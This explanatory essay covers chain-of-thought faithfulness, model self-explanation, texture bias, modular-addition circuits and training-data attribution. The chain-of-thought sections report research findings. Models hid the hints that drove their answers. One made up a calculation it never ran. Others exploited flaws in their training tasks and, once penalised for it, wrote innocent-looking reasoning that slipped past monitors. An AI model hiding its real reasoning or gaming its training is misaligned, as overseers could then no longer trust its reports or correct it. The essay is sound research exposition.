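A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes in this way before its answer, either because a user asks it to think step by step or because its training rewarded it for doing so. If x is the question, c the chain of thought and y the answer, the model M produces first c and then y:

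c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The bar means "given", so the answer depends on both the question and the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm. By the last step, the 13 is already in the text, so the model only has to add 5, 12 and 13.

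A chain can help produce the answer in this way and still leave out what decided it, because the question x influences every word of the chain as well as the answer. Suppose a lender's language model reads the florist's application and writes that her income is uneven, her savings would last two months and the risk is therefore too high. Each of these statements makes a refusal more likely. But if the model would have described the same income as "healthy seasonal trade" in a dentist's application, then her profession decided the case, even though it doesn't appear in the chain.

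A model can also answer first and justify the answer afterwards. The justification can't have contributed to the answer, but it could still correctly describe how the model reached it. Siegel and colleagues tried both orders in their test with inserted words, which measures whether explanations mention a word more often when it has a larger effect. With the largest Llama 2 model, writing the explanation first lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.30 on the task about contradictory sentences and from 0.08 to 0.04 on the common-sense quiz. Explanations written first did better only on a third task, which asked which of two sentences violates common sense (0.24 against 0.17). So in these older models, reasoning written before the answer was not generally a better guide to what had influenced the answer.

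A report on a model's internal states is a claim about the model itself, for example that a certain feature responds to city names, or that the answer would change if a certain sentence were removed from the prompt. Researchers can test whether such a claim is true.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known false report by a language model about its own reasoning concerns the sum of 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds these numbers without writing out any steps. The graphs show two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other determines the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough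 to single out 95.

When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues had already made the same argument about self-explanations in general. They added that a model could in principle give more accurate explanations, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation.

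In this case, the model described its arithmetic after giving the answer. The case shows that a model can be wrong about its own arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer. Barez and colleagues nevertheless count it as evidence against chains of thought. If the model had first written that 6 plus 9 is 15 and carried the 1, it could have read those digits and used them.

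Anthropic's researchers also examined chains of thought. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, which matched its written steps. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The graphs miss a lot, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. In another trial, the prompt included a hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 to get the intermediate value it needed, 0.8, and wrote that this was the cosine.

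### Hints and reordered options

Following a computation like this takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most of the evidence on chains of thought comes from experiments that need only the model's text.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by a few worked examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

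Later experiments mostly place a hint in the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first ask a model a question without a hint and note its answer, say B. They then ask it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep only the questions on which the model switches to C, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The hint must have influenced these answers, so a complete explanation would mention it.

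In the most cited results, which Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. In a separate experiment, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without this training. Training for longer reasoning seems to help, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 percentage points, so the rate also depends on the experiment.

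*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time on average. The average varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for hints labelled "consistency" to 79.4% for those labelled "unethical". GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged consistency hints only 16.7% of the time.

The figures also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. The percentages above come from using a language model as the judge. *Lie to Me* also used a program that searches for set patterns of words. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the program found acknowledgements in 97.3% of chains and the judge in 53.9%. Zaman and Srivastava warn against simple word searches because a chain can contain the word "professor" without stating that the professor's opinion made any difference. A rise from 25% to 70% doesn't show that newer models report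 their reasons more accurately unless the hints and the judge stayed the same.

### Four criteria and a count of papers

An omitted hint is only one way for a chain of thought to go wrong. Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for a faithful chain:

- Causal relevance: the steps make a difference to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
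- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning. If the prompt in the triangle example contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 cm without mentioning that line, its stated steps are not the reason for the answer.
- Completeness: the chain discloses every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

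Soundness fits badly with the other three criteria, because a chain of thought that accurately records a model's mistaken reasoning is faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not a strict requirement for faithfulness, but they also call the four criteria "jointly necessary". The first three are enough to decide whether a chain describes what the model did. Soundness matters more to someone who wants to rely on the argument.

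Some chains of thought contain errors that the model silently corrects. In one example, a model calculates the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

Causal relevance is hard to test. Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that the step had little effect. But the model may also have memorised the root, in which case it could have used the step when it was present and its memory when it wasn't. Barez and colleagues themselves say that models often have several routes to one answer, and that another route can take over when researchers block the first.

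Barez and colleagues think a model's chain of thought diverges from its computation mainly because the model processes information along several routes in parallel. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the result, recognise part of the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all at once. A sentence can describe only one of these. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models, but Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones, which have the same basic architecture.

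To find out how many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations, they also collected the 1,000 most recent papers, as of early June 2025, that mention chains of thought in the abstract and have at least eight pages. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and sorted it into one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that rests on the visible reasoning. In 18.6% of papers, the method depended on the chain as an account of the model's computation, for example because people diagnosed the model's errors by reading it. In another 3.1%, an argument about safety or deployment depended on it, bringing the total to 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations, but no method or argument about safety or deployment depended on them.

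The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 38% in work on autonomous systems (14 of 37). Barez and colleagues also describe law and finance as above average, but only 3 of 13 papers counted there, and one fewer would have put the share below average. The 21.7% figure shows that many researchers needed evidence of faithfulness, and Barez and colleagues think that few took the problem seriously enough. It doesn't show that these papers are wrong, because someone who reads a chain to find where a calculation went wrong may succeed even if the chain omits other influences.

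### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint experiments don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't include every influence on a computation that runs along many paths at once, so it may describe some influences accurately but omit the hint. They repeated the usual experiment with three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by the usual standard for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

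In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. In another test, they altered a model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Many of the chains that failed the hint test were therefore connected to the answer in some way.

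They also tested whether more attempts would bring out the missing hint. They had each model answer each question 128 times and kept the n attempts that ended in the hinted answer. If m of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this probability came close to 90% for one model at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly helped.

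Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as evidence that the explanations are incomplete, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. If every attempt independently had a 15% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one mention. They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But the growth would differ if the starting rates differed enough, since a rate of 0.5% per attempt rises only to about 8% after 16 attempts. The rate after 16 attempts also doesn't describe what a refused applicant would see, because the applicant gets only one explanation.

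Their best experiment separates the hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the chain. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question x and chain c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the chain the model writes when it sees the hint. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

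Suppose the model gives answer C a probability of 0.1 without the professor's opinion. If the researchers add the opinion but keep the original chain of thought, the probability rises to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. If they leave out the opinion but insert the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.3.

The professor's hint had an indirect effect reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. The chains also lowered the probability of the other options. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata, which gives the answer away directly, and usually smaller for black squares.

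This refutes the claim that such chains have no effect on the decision, but it doesn't make them good explanations. If a model argues for C because the prompt says a professor favours C, its chain will make C more likely even after the professor's opinion is removed, and would do so even if the model had invented the whole argument. The florist's chain about uneven income could also have a large indirect effect and still hide the role of her profession. These chains may meet Barez and colleagues' criterion of relevance, but they don't meet the criterion of completeness.

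Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention the hint doesn't by itself prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful. They also report a serious weakness in their measurements. Only 36% of the chains that their automated judge marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and the judge found only 31% of the chains that did. Their results held up when they repeated the two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

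### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back, so those results help cause the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to hide their intentions from a monitor when they need the chain of thought to do a task. Some harmful behaviour requires a lot of planning, so the plan may well appear in the text. Bowen Baker and colleagues found signs in chains of thought that models were exploiting flaws in their training tasks instead of solving them.

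A monitor, whether a person or a program, can work with an incomplete explanation as long as the text reveals enough of a bad plan. This is a much lower standard than an applicant or a doctor should apply, and chains of thought seem to meet it fairly often. But Baker and colleagues also found that models penalised in training for suspicious reasoning learned to write innocent-looking chains and went on cheating. After such training, a harmless-looking chain is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

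Even when a model needs to write something before it answers, the text doesn't have to be readable reasoning. Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models to solve certain problems using meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which gave the models more computation without any visible steps. Anthropic's cosine example shows that a model won't necessarily report its reasoning honestly just because a problem is hard. The model needed intermediate steps, couldn't carry them out, and made them up. The text is probably most informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve at once but the model can do each step.

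Some researchers defend chains of thought even when the text doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A model might diagnose a patient by recalling a similar case but justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine, and a doctor can still check whether that justification is sound. This works as long as the doctor treats it as an argument for the diagnosis, not as evidence of how the model will decide about the next patient. Such a justification wouldn't help the florist, who wants to know why this model refused her.

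Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a standard for models even though people also misreport their own reasons. They argue that people in critical professions face other checks, such as documents and licensing, and that training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its text. Developers are also freer to inspect a model's activations than anyone is to inspect a person's brain.

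### Training models to describe themselves

Several groups have tried to train models to give better explanations. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies during training, but this only partly worked, since the models often went back to plausible but false explanations on complex problems. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained models to report when they exploit a flaw in a task. Zaman and Srivastava say it is unclear whether this carries over to other situations, because the tests closely resembled the training data.

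In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took the correct explanations from measurements instead of from people. They ran an experiment on a model, then trained a copy of it to state the result. This training rewards agreement with what the model does, so it avoids the flaw that Madsen and colleagues saw in explanations learned from human examples. Li and colleagues used three kinds of question.

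To ask about a feature, the researchers took its direction from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B and inserted it into the explaining model's input as if it were a word. The model had to describe which texts activate that feature. A language model compared the descriptions with existing labels for 1,550 features left out of the training. The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, compared with 40 for an untrained copy and 59 for a method that repeated the label of the most similar feature in the training data.

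For questions about interventions inside the model, researchers gave it a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of the model's activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explaining model had to predict whether the next word would change and, if so, to what.

For questions about hints, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what it would be. Li and colleagues then checked this by removing the hint and running the original model again. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. These are the shares of explanations that were right about both parts, with Qwen3-8B as the model to explain:

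| Explaining model | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases. Training made a large difference. Qwen3-8B also explained itself better than the other model explained it, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings.

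The experiment on features suggests that a model may explain itself well simply because its activations resemble those it has to describe. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, described its features as well as its own copy did, with scores of about 77. A much larger but less similar Llama model scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a translation between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues also link performance to how similar the models' activations are.

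The trained reports have other limits. The copy explains the original model, which stays fixed, so once training has changed the copy, it is no longer strictly describing itself. The test questions contained the same kind of hint as the training questions, so the score of 83% doesn't show that the model would notice another kind of influence, such as an applicant's profession. The copy also learned to describe features from imperfect labels, and its descriptions inherit their errors. Its descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did (a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43), but this is stronger evidence of flaws in the labels than of self-knowledge. The questions about hints and interventions don't have this problem, because their correct answers were measured.

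Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check these reports with more rigorous methods. In the florist's case, the lender can delete her profession and run the application again to see whether the refusal stands, which takes about as much effort as asking the model. A trained report would save more work on questions about the model's internal parts, where experiments are slow and need expertise, but more than a third of the reports about interventions on those parts were wrong.

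## What training makes a network learn

A model's accurate self-report and an attribution graph each apply only to the model they describe. Researchers could avoid much of the work of studying each model separately if they knew what a given architecture and kind of training usually produce. Kim asked for a science of models that would provide this knowledge.

### Cats with elephant skin

Her example, that image networks rely more on texture than on shape, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur point to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which of them a network used. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they had trained only on photographs and might fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore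 made 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. These are the shares of answers that followed each cue:

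| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shares leave out answers that matched neither cue. There were many of these because the repainting made a lot of images hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. A variant of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of images in ImageNet, the usual training collection. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning shapes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network scored only 10% on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them followed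 shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% when trained on the original images. Changing the images thus made more difference than changing between the four architectures.

Some later networks are much closer to people in how much they rely on shape. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters followed shape in 87% of its decisions. The claim that neural networks see texture is therefore too general, and anyone who relies on it should check that it holds for the network in question.

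Suppose a heatmap of an elephant photograph highlights the animal's contour. The pixels there show both the outline and the edge of the skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet probably used the skin texture, while one trained on the repainted images probably used the outline. These are only guesses about this photograph, since even the ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in about a fifth of its decisions. They can be tested by keeping the outline, repainting the skin and seeing whether the answer changes.

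### How a small network adds

The texture finding describes what a network relies on, but not how it computes its answer. Researchers have worked out almost the entire computation for one simple task, modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clocks, in which 10 + 3 = 1 because the hours start again after 12. In general, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for p = 113 and then reverse engineered it.

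The network represents each number as an angle. The number a becomes 2πka/p, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The attention and MLP layers then add the angles, using an identity from school trigonometry (with w = 2πk/p):

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

There is a similar identity for the sine. The last step gives every possible answer c the score

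cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, we divide the circle into seven steps of 51.4 degrees. The 5 is at 257.1 degrees and the 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, or a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the 2. The scores agree:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
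| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency does not separate the right answer clearly enough from the wrong ones. At k = 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer gets 5, its neighbours get −1.97, and no wrong answer gets more than about 2.6.

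This account covers more of the network's computation, and holds up better under testing, than most explanations of trained networks. Nanda and colleagues tested it by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the values of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas raised the error by only 3%.

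### From memorising to generalising

One network trained to do sums soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned the general method well before the jump. They trained it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorised answers and rotation both fit the training sums, but rotation needs smaller weights, so training gradually shifts towards it. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs. It then built up the rotation until epoch 9,400, but the memorised part still added noise to its answers on unseen sums. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part. *A Toy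 Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorised one. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the jump.

Two measures reveal the change before the accuracy does:

- Restricted loss is the error when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It starts to fall while the ordinary error on unseen sums is still flat.
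- Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those five frequencies are missing. A network that answers from memory hardly needs them, so a rise in this error shows that it has begun to rely on rotation.

Excluded loss rose thousands of epochs before the jump. But to calculate either measure, Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies, which they had read off the finished network. The measures explain the jump in hindsight, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when one will happen.

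*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes measuring how strongly a few frequencies dominate a layer, whichever frequencies they are. This measure tracks progress on modular addition, but for modular multiplication a better indicator is whether sines or cosines dominate. Getting an early warning therefore requires a rough idea of what the network will learn.

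### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some of them added in another way. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. It requires the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues fixed all the attention weights at the same value, the network instead learned what they call the Pizza. It puts both numbers on the circle, takes the point halfway between them and works out which slice of the circle that point lies in. The score of c is then approximately

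|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and the Clock scores the right answer 1 in both cases. The Pizza scores it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their halfway point is near the centre, where the slices are narrow.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula for 75%. The network's accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, because it failed on pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite on that circle. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

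Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. All of these networks had perfect accuracy on unseen sums. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. They didn't work out how the other networks add.

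Two papers from 2025 dispute that the algorithms differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors as 91 can, but the neurons of each frequency still respond to a limited set of answers, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

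In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, over 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc of halfway points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

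The disc is good evidence that the two networks share their first step, but it doesn't explain why their outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how heavily the score of the right answer depends on a − b, using a scale from 0 to 1 where lower values mean heavier dependence. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The networks may process the same disc differently in later steps. The shared description is also too general for us to predict whether a network will give the right answer a lower score for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4.

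### Explanations that have to survive retraining

Model multiplicity means that many models can be equally accurate but work differently inside. Méloux and colleagues studied a different problem, in which one network has many explanations. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks that differ only in their random starting weights can do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on unusual inputs. In the same year, Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues pointed out that explanations of the same decision can differ between equally accurate models.

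Suppose the lender retrains its network every three months. Using the January network, it refuses the florist because of her profession. Using the April network, which is just as accurate, it refuses her because her income is uneven. Faithful letters would give her a different reason each time, so changing profession because of the January letter may not help her in April. The lender could keep the January network for applicants who reapply, or train several networks and tell her which reasons apply in all of them. Rudin treats multiplicity as an opportunity, because one of the equally accurate models may be readable.

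In modular addition, the explanation "the network adds modulo 59" is true of every network that learns the task, and "it combines several frequencies" is true of many. "It multiplies using attention" may become false if someone changes the attention weights and retrains the network. The more detailed an explanation is, the less likely it is to still be true after retraining, which is a problem for people who need the detail.

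Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that reverse engineering can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call the conjecture that people can understand these algorithms the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Nanda and colleagues' network supports it. The networks without circles don't refute it, but they don't yet support it.

### Tracing a decision to training examples

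If training data can teach a network to prefer texture, one way to explain a decision is to identify the training examples responsible for it. Responsibility usually means causal influence, which is how much the output would change if the network had trained without that example.

Suppose a very simple model predicts how many payments a borrower will miss by multiplying her number of debts by a weight w. Three past borrowers had one debt each and missed one payment each. A fourth had ten debts and missed twenty payments. The weight with the smallest squared error is

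w = (1 + 1 + 1 + 200) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 100) = 1.97

so the model predicts 1.97 missed payments for a new applicant with one debt. The three borrowers with one debt look exactly like her, but removing one of them and retraining only changes the prediction to 1.98. Without the borrower with ten debts, it falls to 1. A search for the most similar training examples would return the three borrowers who hardly mattered and miss the one who did.

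Nobody can retrain a large network once for every training example, so researchers estimate the effect. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought a method from statistics, influence functions, to deep learning. With n training examples, the estimated change in an output f when example z is missing is

(1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes with each weight, H is the curvature of the average training error, and ∇f measures how each weight affects the output. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing z would move the weights only slightly.

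| Borrower removed | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| One with one debt | +0.010 | +0.009 |
| The one with ten debts | −0.97 | −0.03 |

The estimate correctly ranks the borrower with ten debts first, but it understates his influence by a factor of about 34 because removing him changes the weight a lot. In a network with a trillion weights, H would also have 10²⁴ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

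Even exact retraining without an example can mislead researchers about that example's influence. If a sentence occurs a hundred times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, although the model may have memorised the sentence from those copies. A retrained network may also differ from the original because of its random starting weights. To separate this effect from the effect of removing the example, researchers would have to retrain many times with the example and many times without it.

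Madsen and colleagues say that their language model Steerling-8B traces its outputs to training data as well as to input words and concepts. In their repair procedure, a developer examines an output, retrieves "similar training data" and adjusts a concept. Similar documents can help someone find out what a concept covers or whether the model has copied a text, but they don't show that the model would have answered differently if it hadn't been trained on them. To test that, the developers could train smaller models with and without a group of retrieved documents.

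### Theories of what networks will learn

It would be better still to predict what a network will learn before training it. Modular addition has the most detailed theory of this kind. McCracken and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen frequencies, m, a network needs so that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

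Here n is the number the network divides by. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For n = 1,000,000, thirteen are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many values of n and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

Other papers have studied how the frequencies arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition among frequencies inside each neuron, which it calls a lottery ticket mechanism. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) approximates the path of training, assuming that the weights start very small. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a small set of frequencies also appears in networks that process their inputs one at a time.

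The networks in this work are still tiny. The theory in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) covers a network with one hidden layer and no constants. Modular addition is only a small part of what language models learn. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, only the path that computed the last digit used modular addition.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach called learning mechanics. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions. Under certain assumptions, its training can be solved exactly, and it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Similarly, ordinary networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

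Another example concerns the first layer of weights, W₁, after training:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

The average is taken over the data, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. In the lender's network, this means the first layer gives the most weight to the inputs, or combinations of inputs, that most affect the score across all applicants. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate, and say it has only partial theoretical explanations. They also acknowledge that no unified framework exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

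Learning mechanics mostly predicts averages, such as how the error falls as a model grows. Simon and colleagues don't want it to describe everything, and they expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. The theory of modular addition explains a particular algorithm, but only in small, handcrafted cases. Neither provides a theory of particular algorithms in large networks, which would be needed to explain why a large language model refused the florist.

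## Restricting the form of the computation

Nobody can yet predict which algorithm a large network will learn, but developers can choose which kinds of computation to allow. For example, the lender could switch to a model that adds up points for six named factors. Such restrictions can reduce accuracy or increase computing time, and they are much harder to apply to photographs and text than to loan applications.

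### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's predictions. She argues that this model can't match the black box perfectly, because then people could use the explanation instead and wouldn't need the black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong have little reason to trust any of them.

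The lender can sometimes tell, though, because it has both models and can run them on the florist's application to see whether they agree. But it can't see whether they agree for the same reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model with race as an input could imitate the scores fairly well whether or not COMPAS uses race.

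Rudin's argument also assumes that an explanation is a copy of the whole model. But "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" describes only how one decision would change, and the lender can check that it is exactly true by running the black box again. Rudin considers such statements generally insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person. That is a fair objection to their usefulness, but they can still be correct without making the black box redundant.

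Rudin also objects to complexity itself. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account separately. She suspects that many judges don't know this, and says they would notice the omission at once in a short list of factors.

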